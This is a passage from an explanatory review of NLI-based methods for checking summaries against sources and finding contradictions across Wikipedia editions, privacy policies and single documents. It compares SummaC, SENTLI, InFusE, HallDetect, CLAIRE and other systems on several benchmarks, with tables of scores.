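| Whole | Sentences | 76.4 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Best few sentences, joined | Sentences | 76.1 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Single sentences | Sentences | 75.1 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Single sentences | Smaller units | 71.4 | 71.6 | 71.4 |

With the main model, splitting the summary improves results by about four points, but splitting the source as well lowers them by a little over one. With the RoBERTa models, keeping the source whole is 12 to 16 points worse than using single sentences. Glover and colleagues therefore warn that the benefit of a longer premise depends on the NLI model.

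It isn't clear why some models do better than others on whole articles. Longer training examples don't explain it, since ANLI's premises are on average nearly twice as long as VitaminC's. Laban and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern. With a model trained only on MNLI, their zero-shot method scored 57.4 on whole articles and 70.3 on single sentences. With a model also trained on VitaminC, it scored 73.1 and 72.1. They still recommended single sentences, which is reasonable advice for an untested model, because those scores vary much less from one model to another than scores on whole articles.

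Even for the main model, the advantage of using whole articles depends on the measure. In FRANK's original test, which compares a method's scores with graded human judgments, the rank correlation was 0.36 with single sentences and 0.29 with whole articles.

In their conclusion, Schuster and colleagues recommend an ordinary whole-text classifier when the hypothesis is short and the premise fits the model's input limit. They recommend splitting the text when it is too long or when the user wants to see the evidence.

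Glover and colleagues also found that they could not reproduce the published baseline, SummaC's zero-shot score of 72.1. They got 75.1 using the entailment score alone, as the SummaC paper describes, and 69.0 using entailment minus contradiction, the default in SummaC's published code. They attribute the mismatch to cut-offs tuned on the test data instead of the validation data, and say the SummaC team confirmed this tuning to them.

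In the corrected baseline, the older NLI model scores 75.1, almost two points above SENTLI's 73.3. Both results come from averaging entailment scores on single sentences, with cut-offs tuned on validation data. The gain that Schuster and colleagues report may therefore have come from the scoring formula rather than a better model. The two teams may have used different software to split text into sentences, but switching splitters changed the average by only 0.1 in Glover and colleagues' tests.

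### Summary sentences that combine several facts

A good summary often merges facts from different parts of its source into one sentence, so no single source sentence supports all of it. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, estimated how often this happens by matching words between summaries and sources. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within five consecutive sentences. In summaries of government reports and chemistry papers, the evidence for most of these summary sentences was spread over 15 sentences or more, so larger chunks would often miss part of it too.

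Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary sentence saying that the airline Lufthansa has begun a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. When an NLI model compared the full sentence with each sentence of the article, all the scores were very low, and the highest went to a sentence about the number of passengers affected. After the researchers split the summary sentence in two, the part about the legal challenge scored much higher and matched the right sentence.

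Their own method, InFusE, uses a premise of variable size. It ranks the source sentences and adds them to the premise one at a time, running the NLI model after each addition, until the neutral score stops falling. One version also splits summary sentences into simpler ones. They used the same VitaminC and MNLI model for InFusE and the earlier methods, so the SENTLI row below shows results for only the reranking procedure, not the T5 model.

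The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method scores a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would give 50. The last column averages the results for chemistry papers, other scientific papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and groups of news articles.

| Method | XSum news | CNN/Daily Mail news | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
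| Whole source, in chunks | 72.8 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 70.3 | 74.5 | 60.3 |
| SENTLI reranking, K = 5 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 57.7 |
| InFusE | 73.4 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| InFusE, split sentences | 73.2 | 73.3 | 63.2 |

Reranking beats the single best sentence on short news articles but does worse on the other material, where it might have been expected to help most. On the chemistry papers, it scored 50.1, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker result on groups of news articles to repetition, since a premise with a fixed number of sentences can fill up with several versions of the same fact. The five datasets contain only 563 summaries in total, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Using the whole source also gave poor results, but that method averages the scores of all the chunks, so a claim with perfect support in one chunk still gets a low score if the others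 are irrelevant.

WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset on which Kamoi and colleagues found larger chunks better than single sentences, offers a cleaner comparison. Its supported and partly supported sentences need 3.1 sentences of evidence on average. A larger T5 model trained on WiCE scored 72.1 F1 using the best chunk. Using the seven best sentences joined together, it scored 71.1 when it had ranked each sentence in isolation and 72.9 when it had ranked them with their surrounding text. It scored 78.0 with the annotators' evidence, while people scored 83.3. Better retrieval could therefore close about half of the gap between the model and people, but the model also makes mistakes when it is given the right evidence.

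Splitting the claim helps here too. When Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 break each sentence into separate claims, a T5-large model with no training on WiCE improved from 79.2 to 83.3 on the ROC measure. This seems to conflict with Glover and colleagues, who gained nothing from units smaller than a sentence. A plausible explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that splitting helps with dense sentences and mostly adds noise to short ones like those in CNN/Daily Mail summaries. In their table, splitting lowers the score on that dataset and raises it on the scientific papers.

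### Consistency checkers in 2025 and 2026

Language models still add unsupported claims to summaries. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies did so at rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. SummaC also remains in use. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) uses its trained version to score summaries of Indian court judgments.

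Such scores need care in some areas, including legal text. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers, including both versions of SummaC, on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. A reliable checker should give the same score before and after, but all six gave different scores after at least some of the changes. The two SummaC versions' scores changed moderately overall, and most noticeably after negation and further shortening. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, was among the steadiest but also had trouble with negation.

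Expert writers wrote the science fiction summaries, so most of their content is presumably accurate, yet zero-shot SummaC gave them an average score of only 0.11. Adding two sentences of context on each side of the retrieved evidence raised the average to 0.14. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject nearly all such summaries. The retrieval step, which picked source sentences by similarity before any NLI model processed them, may partly explain the low scores. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so their test measures how stable the scores are, not how often they are right.

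HallDetect, which compares claims with chunks of several sizes, first uses a language model to list the claims in a summary. For each claim, it separately finds the chunk that best supports the claim and the chunk that most contradicts it, then subtracts the contradiction score from the support score. SENTLI's reranking also selects both kinds of evidence but gives them to the model together. HallDetect flags the entire summary if the contradiction score equals or exceeds the support score for any claim, a rule close to hard aggregation.

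This makes it good at catching errors but prone to false alarms. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* reports that HallDetect caught at least 96% of unfaithful news summaries, but 36% to 42% of its alarms were false, as were about four in five of its alarms on dialogue summaries. On the news summaries, its F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.32 to 0.59 for language models used as judges. But those judges were 2024 models with seven to nine billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer, and the paper doesn't compare HallDetect with SummaC or MiniCheck. Prompting also matters, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 12 language models as fact checkers and found that a few worked examples in the prompt improved them significantly.

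Hobbs and Hinson give a more recent comparison on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets that also uses balanced accuracy. On its CNN portion, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, a small checker based on DeBERTa scores 70.1. The six systems with the highest averages across the benchmark, several with 27 billion parameters, score between 63.9 and 67.8 there. A general-purpose frontier model, which the paper doesn't name, scored 75.0 on a sample of the same data. Small checkers can still compete with much larger specialised ones on this task, but probably not with the best general models.

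GauntletScore combines three models, checks the parts of each claim separately and accepts a claim only if its parts hold. It scores 76.5 on the CNN portion, but its margin over the frontier model means little, because the portion has only 57 unfaithful summaries and Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. It correctly classified 15 summaries that one of its component models got wrong when checking each summary as a whole. In eight of them, the difference came from checking the summary one sentence at a time. The same strictness hurts it on WiCE, where it accepts 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for that component model alone.

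## Can it find contradictions between documents?

In the contract and summary tests, someone had already chosen the statements to check. A person with ten news reports on the same event may instead want to know whether any report makes a claim that the others dispute. For this case, Schuster and colleagues use every sentence in a document cluster (a group of documents on the same topic) as a hypothesis and compare it with all the other documents.

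### Ranking every sentence

Their procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has four steps:

1. Take one sentence from one document as the hypothesis.
2. Score it with SENTLI against every sentence of another document, and keep only the highest contradiction score.
3. Do the same for each remaining document, which gives one score per document.
4. Average those scores.

After repeating this for every sentence in the cluster, sort the sentences by their averages. If *c*(*s*, *t*) is the contradiction score of hypothesis *s* against sentence *t*, then a sentence *s* from document *i*, in a cluster of *n* documents, gets the score

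D(*s*) = [1 / (*n* − 1)] × Σₖ≠ᵢ max *c*(*s*, *t*), with the maximum taken over all sentences *t* in document *k*

The number of model runs grows with the square of the cluster's size. Eleven Wikipedia introductions about the novel *Dracula* have 53 sentences in total and need slightly fewer than 53 × 52 = 2,756 runs, since the method doesn't compare sentences from the same article.

*Dracula* is also the paper's main example. In February 2022, the French article called Bram Stoker, the novel's author, British. Nine other articles called him Irish, and the English introduction didn't give his nationality in its sentence about him. The table uses invented scores to show how the ranking would work.

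| Candidate sentence | Highest contradiction score in each of the other ten articles | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ("British") | 0.90 in nine, 0.10 in one | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Any of the nine "Irish" sentences | 0.90 in one, 0.05 in nine | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| English (no nationality) | 0.05 in all ten | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average puts the French sentence far ahead. The maximum would produce a ten-way tie, because the French sentence contradicts each "Irish" sentence as strongly as each of them contradicts it. This matters to anyone reimplementing the method, because the published algorithm ends with "mean" but at least one machine-converted copy of the paper has "max".

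Averaging also reduces false alarms, which are a major problem in a single long contract. One mistaken score of 0.90 adds less than 0.1 to a sentence's average here.

The same property makes some real disputes hard to detect. Suppose only the Polish and Swedish articles say when Stoker began the book, and they disagree. Each of the two sentences scores 0.90 against the other article and about 0.05 against the remaining nine, for an average of 0.14, the same as an ordinary "Irish" sentence. If the eleven articles split six to five on a question, sentences on both sides score around 0.5. The method is therefore best at finding a single document that disagrees with the rest on a fact that most of them mention.

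A document that disagrees with all the others may still be right, particularly if the others copied from one another. Schuster and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the statements they flag are true. In the *Dracula* case, one could defend either description, because Stoker was born in Dublin in 1847, when all of Ireland was part of the United Kingdom.

### A test with altered articles

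To measure accuracy, Schuster and colleagues needed clusters with a known discrepancy. They started from the 5,000 most visited pages of English Wikipedia and collected the introductions of the matching articles in up to ten other languages: German, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Ukrainian. They then translated everything into English with Google Translate. Popular pages make the task easier, because many of the other editions had no article or only a single sentence for the random pages they tried.

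Schuster and colleagues altered the English introductions one sentence at a time, using the before-and-after sentence pairs in the test portion of VitaminC. For each pair, they found the current sentence that shared the most words with either version, assumed that the closer version agreed with it, and replaced it with the other version. This produced 824 altered articles on 144 topics. In one altered article on Mars, Olympus Mons is the second-highest known mountain in the Solar System, while in the Swedish article it is the highest.

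The table shows how often the altered sentence was ranked first, or among the first five or ten.

| Ranking method | First | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.1% | 46.5% | 73.7% |
| Lowest entailment, SENTLI | 1.5% | 17.4% | 40.3% |
| Highest contradiction, trained on MNLI only | 35.3% | 67.6% | 83.4% |
| Highest contradiction, SENTLI without FEVER and VitaminC | 38.6% | 70.4% | 83.1% |
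| Highest contradiction, SENTLI | 68.2% | 89.1% | 95.2% |

SENTLI's accuracy of 68.2% is four times the chance rate of 17.1%. But that chance rate suggests lists of about six sentences, so the candidates evidently came only from the English introduction, which was known to contain the alteration. With all 53 *Dracula* sentences as candidates, chance would be below 2%. Searching a whole cluster is harder, and the paper gives no accuracy for it.

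Ranking by lowest entailment does far worse than chance. Schuster and colleagues explain that an altered sentence usually still contains facts that other articles support. The Mars sentence, for instance, still correctly calls Olympus Mons the largest volcano. A sentence about something no other article mentions gets less support, even if it is accurate.

### How much does related training data explain?

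Adding FEVER and VitaminC to the training data raises the top-ranked share by almost 30 points. Both datasets come from Wikipedia, and the alterations come from VitaminC. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test "partly in-domain". They used only VitaminC's test portion to avoid pages the model had trained on, and they point out that SENTLI's training had used Wikipedia sentences only as premises.

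Those precautions keep the model from memorizing particular pages, but the alterations are still the kind of edit the model learned to detect from VitaminC. The contract results suggest that this familiarity matters. On contracts, the average F1 of retrieve-and-predict was .415 with FEVER and VitaminC and .420 without them, and precision in finding evidence was only slightly better with them (.412 against .397). If the two datasets had made SENTLI much better at detecting contradictions in general, one would expect a clearer gain on contracts.

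A more favorable explanation is also possible, because encyclopedia articles often disagree about numbers, dates and names, and VitaminC trains a model to notice those differences. That training would help a user check Wikipedia whether or not it carries over to contracts. Telling the two explanations apart would require altered articles from another source, such as news reports, with edits made in a different way.

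A baseline that ranks the English sentences without using the other articles would also help, because some VitaminC edits are annotators' inventions and may read oddly. The altered Mars sentence, for example, describes the planet as the site of Olympus Mons "but far away from Valles Marineris", a canyon on the same planet.

### Three unaltered topics

Schuster and colleagues also ran the method on current articles, where nobody knew in advance whether there was a discrepancy. They present three topics in detail.

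For *Dracula*, the French sentence ranked first of 53. An editor had added the claim in January 2017, according to the page's history, so it had been there for more than five years.

For the actor Cameron Boyce, the top-ranked sentence of 38 came from the Ukrainian article, which dated his death to July 7, 2019. The other ten articles gave July 6. This is the clearest of the three cases because the dates conflict and are easy to check.

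The results for Big Ben were less useful. The top sentence, presumably the one that calls Big Ben "a big newspaper clock", came from the Chinese article, and Schuster and colleagues think it was a translation error. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the characters for a large clock that tells the time can also be read as "big newspaper" and "clock". They suggest the method could be used to find such errors, but for someone checking Wikipedia this is a false alarm.

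The second-ranked of the 72 Big Ben sentences was from the Swedish article, which gives Big Ben's official name as "Great Bell of Westminster". The authors found nothing in the other articles that directly supported it, but nothing seems to contradict it either. Most of the sentences that SENTLI matched against it give the official name of the tower, Elizabeth Tower, rather than that of the bell.

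Two of the four flagged sentences that the paper discusses reveal real disagreements between editions. Four selected examples can't provide an error rate, and Schuster and colleagues did not measure one on real articles or say how many discrepancies the method missed.

### Searching for agreement

The same procedure can search for consensus if it uses the entailment score instead of the contradiction score. For *Dracula*, the highest-scoring sentence was the English article's "Dracula is a novel by Bram Stoker, published in 1897." Every other article supports it, including the French one, because it leaves out the disputed nationality.

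Schuster and colleagues note that the search favors short sentences. Another article entails a sentence only if it supports every detail in it, so sentences with fewer details are more likely to be entailed. If each detail independently has an 80% chance of appearing in another article, a sentence with five details has a 33% chance of full support. A contradiction, however, requires only one conflicting detail.

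The supporting evidence is sometimes weak. The consensus sentence for Boyce gives his dates of birth and death and calls him an American actor. SENTLI's top supporting sentence from the Swedish article lists his films, although another sentence in that article gives both dates and his profession.

### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Comparing every pair of sentences is feasible for eleven introductions but not for an encyclopedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in English Wikipedia that contradict other parts of it. Their estimates imply that it contains roughly 2.4 billion facts, so comparing every pair would take almost 6 × 10¹⁸ model runs. Their system, CLAIRE, instead uses a language model that alternates between searching for relevant passages and checking them.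 It can also look up background to distinguish people or places with similar names.

CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, about half, as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, and it is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some. The 2022 paper has no comparable estimate of how many flags on real text are correct.

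Semnani and colleagues also built a test set of 955 facts, 331 of them inconsistent. More than half of the inconsistencies are numerical, and 23% of the total differ by a single unit, often in a date or year, like the two dates for Boyce's death.

One of their baselines is close to the 2022 method. It retrieves 20 passages for each fact, has GPT-4o label each passage separately as supporting, refuting or neither, and flags the fact if any passage refutes it. On the test facts, the baseline's area under the ROC curve was 72.2, compared with 75.1 for CLAIRE and 50 for guessing. The baseline's F1 of 70.2 was the highest of the three systems they tested, slightly above CLAIRE's 69.6. Judging one passage at a time therefore works almost as well as CLAIRE on this task, at least with a strong model. CLAIRE may also have had a small advantage, because the annotators worked from evidence that it had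 collected.

All the systems often confused different things with the same name, as SENTLI did with the bell and the tower. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged inconsistencies over rounding, translated titles and facts that were true at different times. Even so, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools, although the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several.

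Semnani and colleagues left comparisons between languages to future work. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, compared tables from only nine geography articles in five languages. They reported K2's death rate for climbers as 29.5% in the Chinese edition, 26.5% in the Italian and 26.4% in the German. They calculated the German figure from 80 deaths in 302 ascents, but that rounds to 26.5%, so only the Chinese edition disagrees. Coverage was also very uneven, with 55 tables in the English articles and 10 in the Dutch. *WikiGap* (2025), which presents a tool that shows readers such gaps, cites a large-scale analysis that found facts missing from English Wikipedia too. These gaps weaken Algorithm 1, because an article that omits a fact can't contradict it and so lowers the average.

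Counting editions can be misleading on contested history. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only 2 of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition. A language model classified 91% of the Romanian article's citations as pro-Romanian, while the Hungarian article's were about evenly balanced. If several editions rely on the same national tradition, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Algorithm 1 would flag the tradition with fewer editions.

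Newer language models can read a whole cluster at once, but they don't necessarily report the conflicts in it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models answered a question from texts that supported two different answers. Even when the texts totaled only about 1,000 words, nearly all responses gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for just a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

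### Contradictions within one document

Averaging over documents doesn't help when a document contradicts itself, because there is no majority to compare it with. The system has to find the conflicting pair of sentences directly.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested language models on 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 without any. They asked the model to quote the contradictory sentences, deleted those from the text, and asked again until it found no more. Then they asked it to filter the sentences it had collected. With this method, GPT-4o found the right sentence in 57.1% of the inconsistent documents, up from 53.6% without it. The method made no real difference for a Llama model. GPT-4o also reported contradictions in 39.9% of the consistent documents. Asking it to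 review its own answer reduced that to 14.4%, but also reduced the share of inconsistent documents it recognized from 76% to 67%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) tests sentence-pair NLI more directly, by looking for promises in a company's privacy policy that conflict with practices described elsewhere in the policy. Notion's policy, for example, promises not to disclose user information to advertise third-party products, but also describes disclosing online identifiers through advertising services. Brackin used language models to extract short statements, paired and filtered them, scored the pairs with an NLI model trained on SNLI and MNLI, and sent the high-scoring pairs to three language models for a majority vote. The vote confirmed at least one contradiction at 15 of 123 companies with policies from 2026, and at 42 of 115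 with policies from 2015. The two runs used different filters, so the lower 2026 count doesn't show that policies have improved.

The NLI model produced many false positives and many false negatives. All three judges rejected 562 pairs that the model had given a contradiction score above 0.95. In one, Roblox promised not to share video data and elsewhere described sharing usernames and email addresses, which is a different kind of data. In an earlier pilot that compared longer passages, the judges confirmed 126 pairs as contradictions, but 112 of them had NLI scores too low to be flagged.

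These results probably understate what SENTLI could do. Brackin's NLI model wasn't trained on FEVER or VitaminC, and SENTLI found far fewer of the altered Wikipedia sentences without those datasets. Brackin also counts a pair as contradictory if the promise is misleading, even when both statements could be true, and NLI datasets don't teach a model to recognize that. No privacy experts have checked the judges' verdicts, and in the pilot the judges rejected many pairs that a human reviewer considered contradictions.
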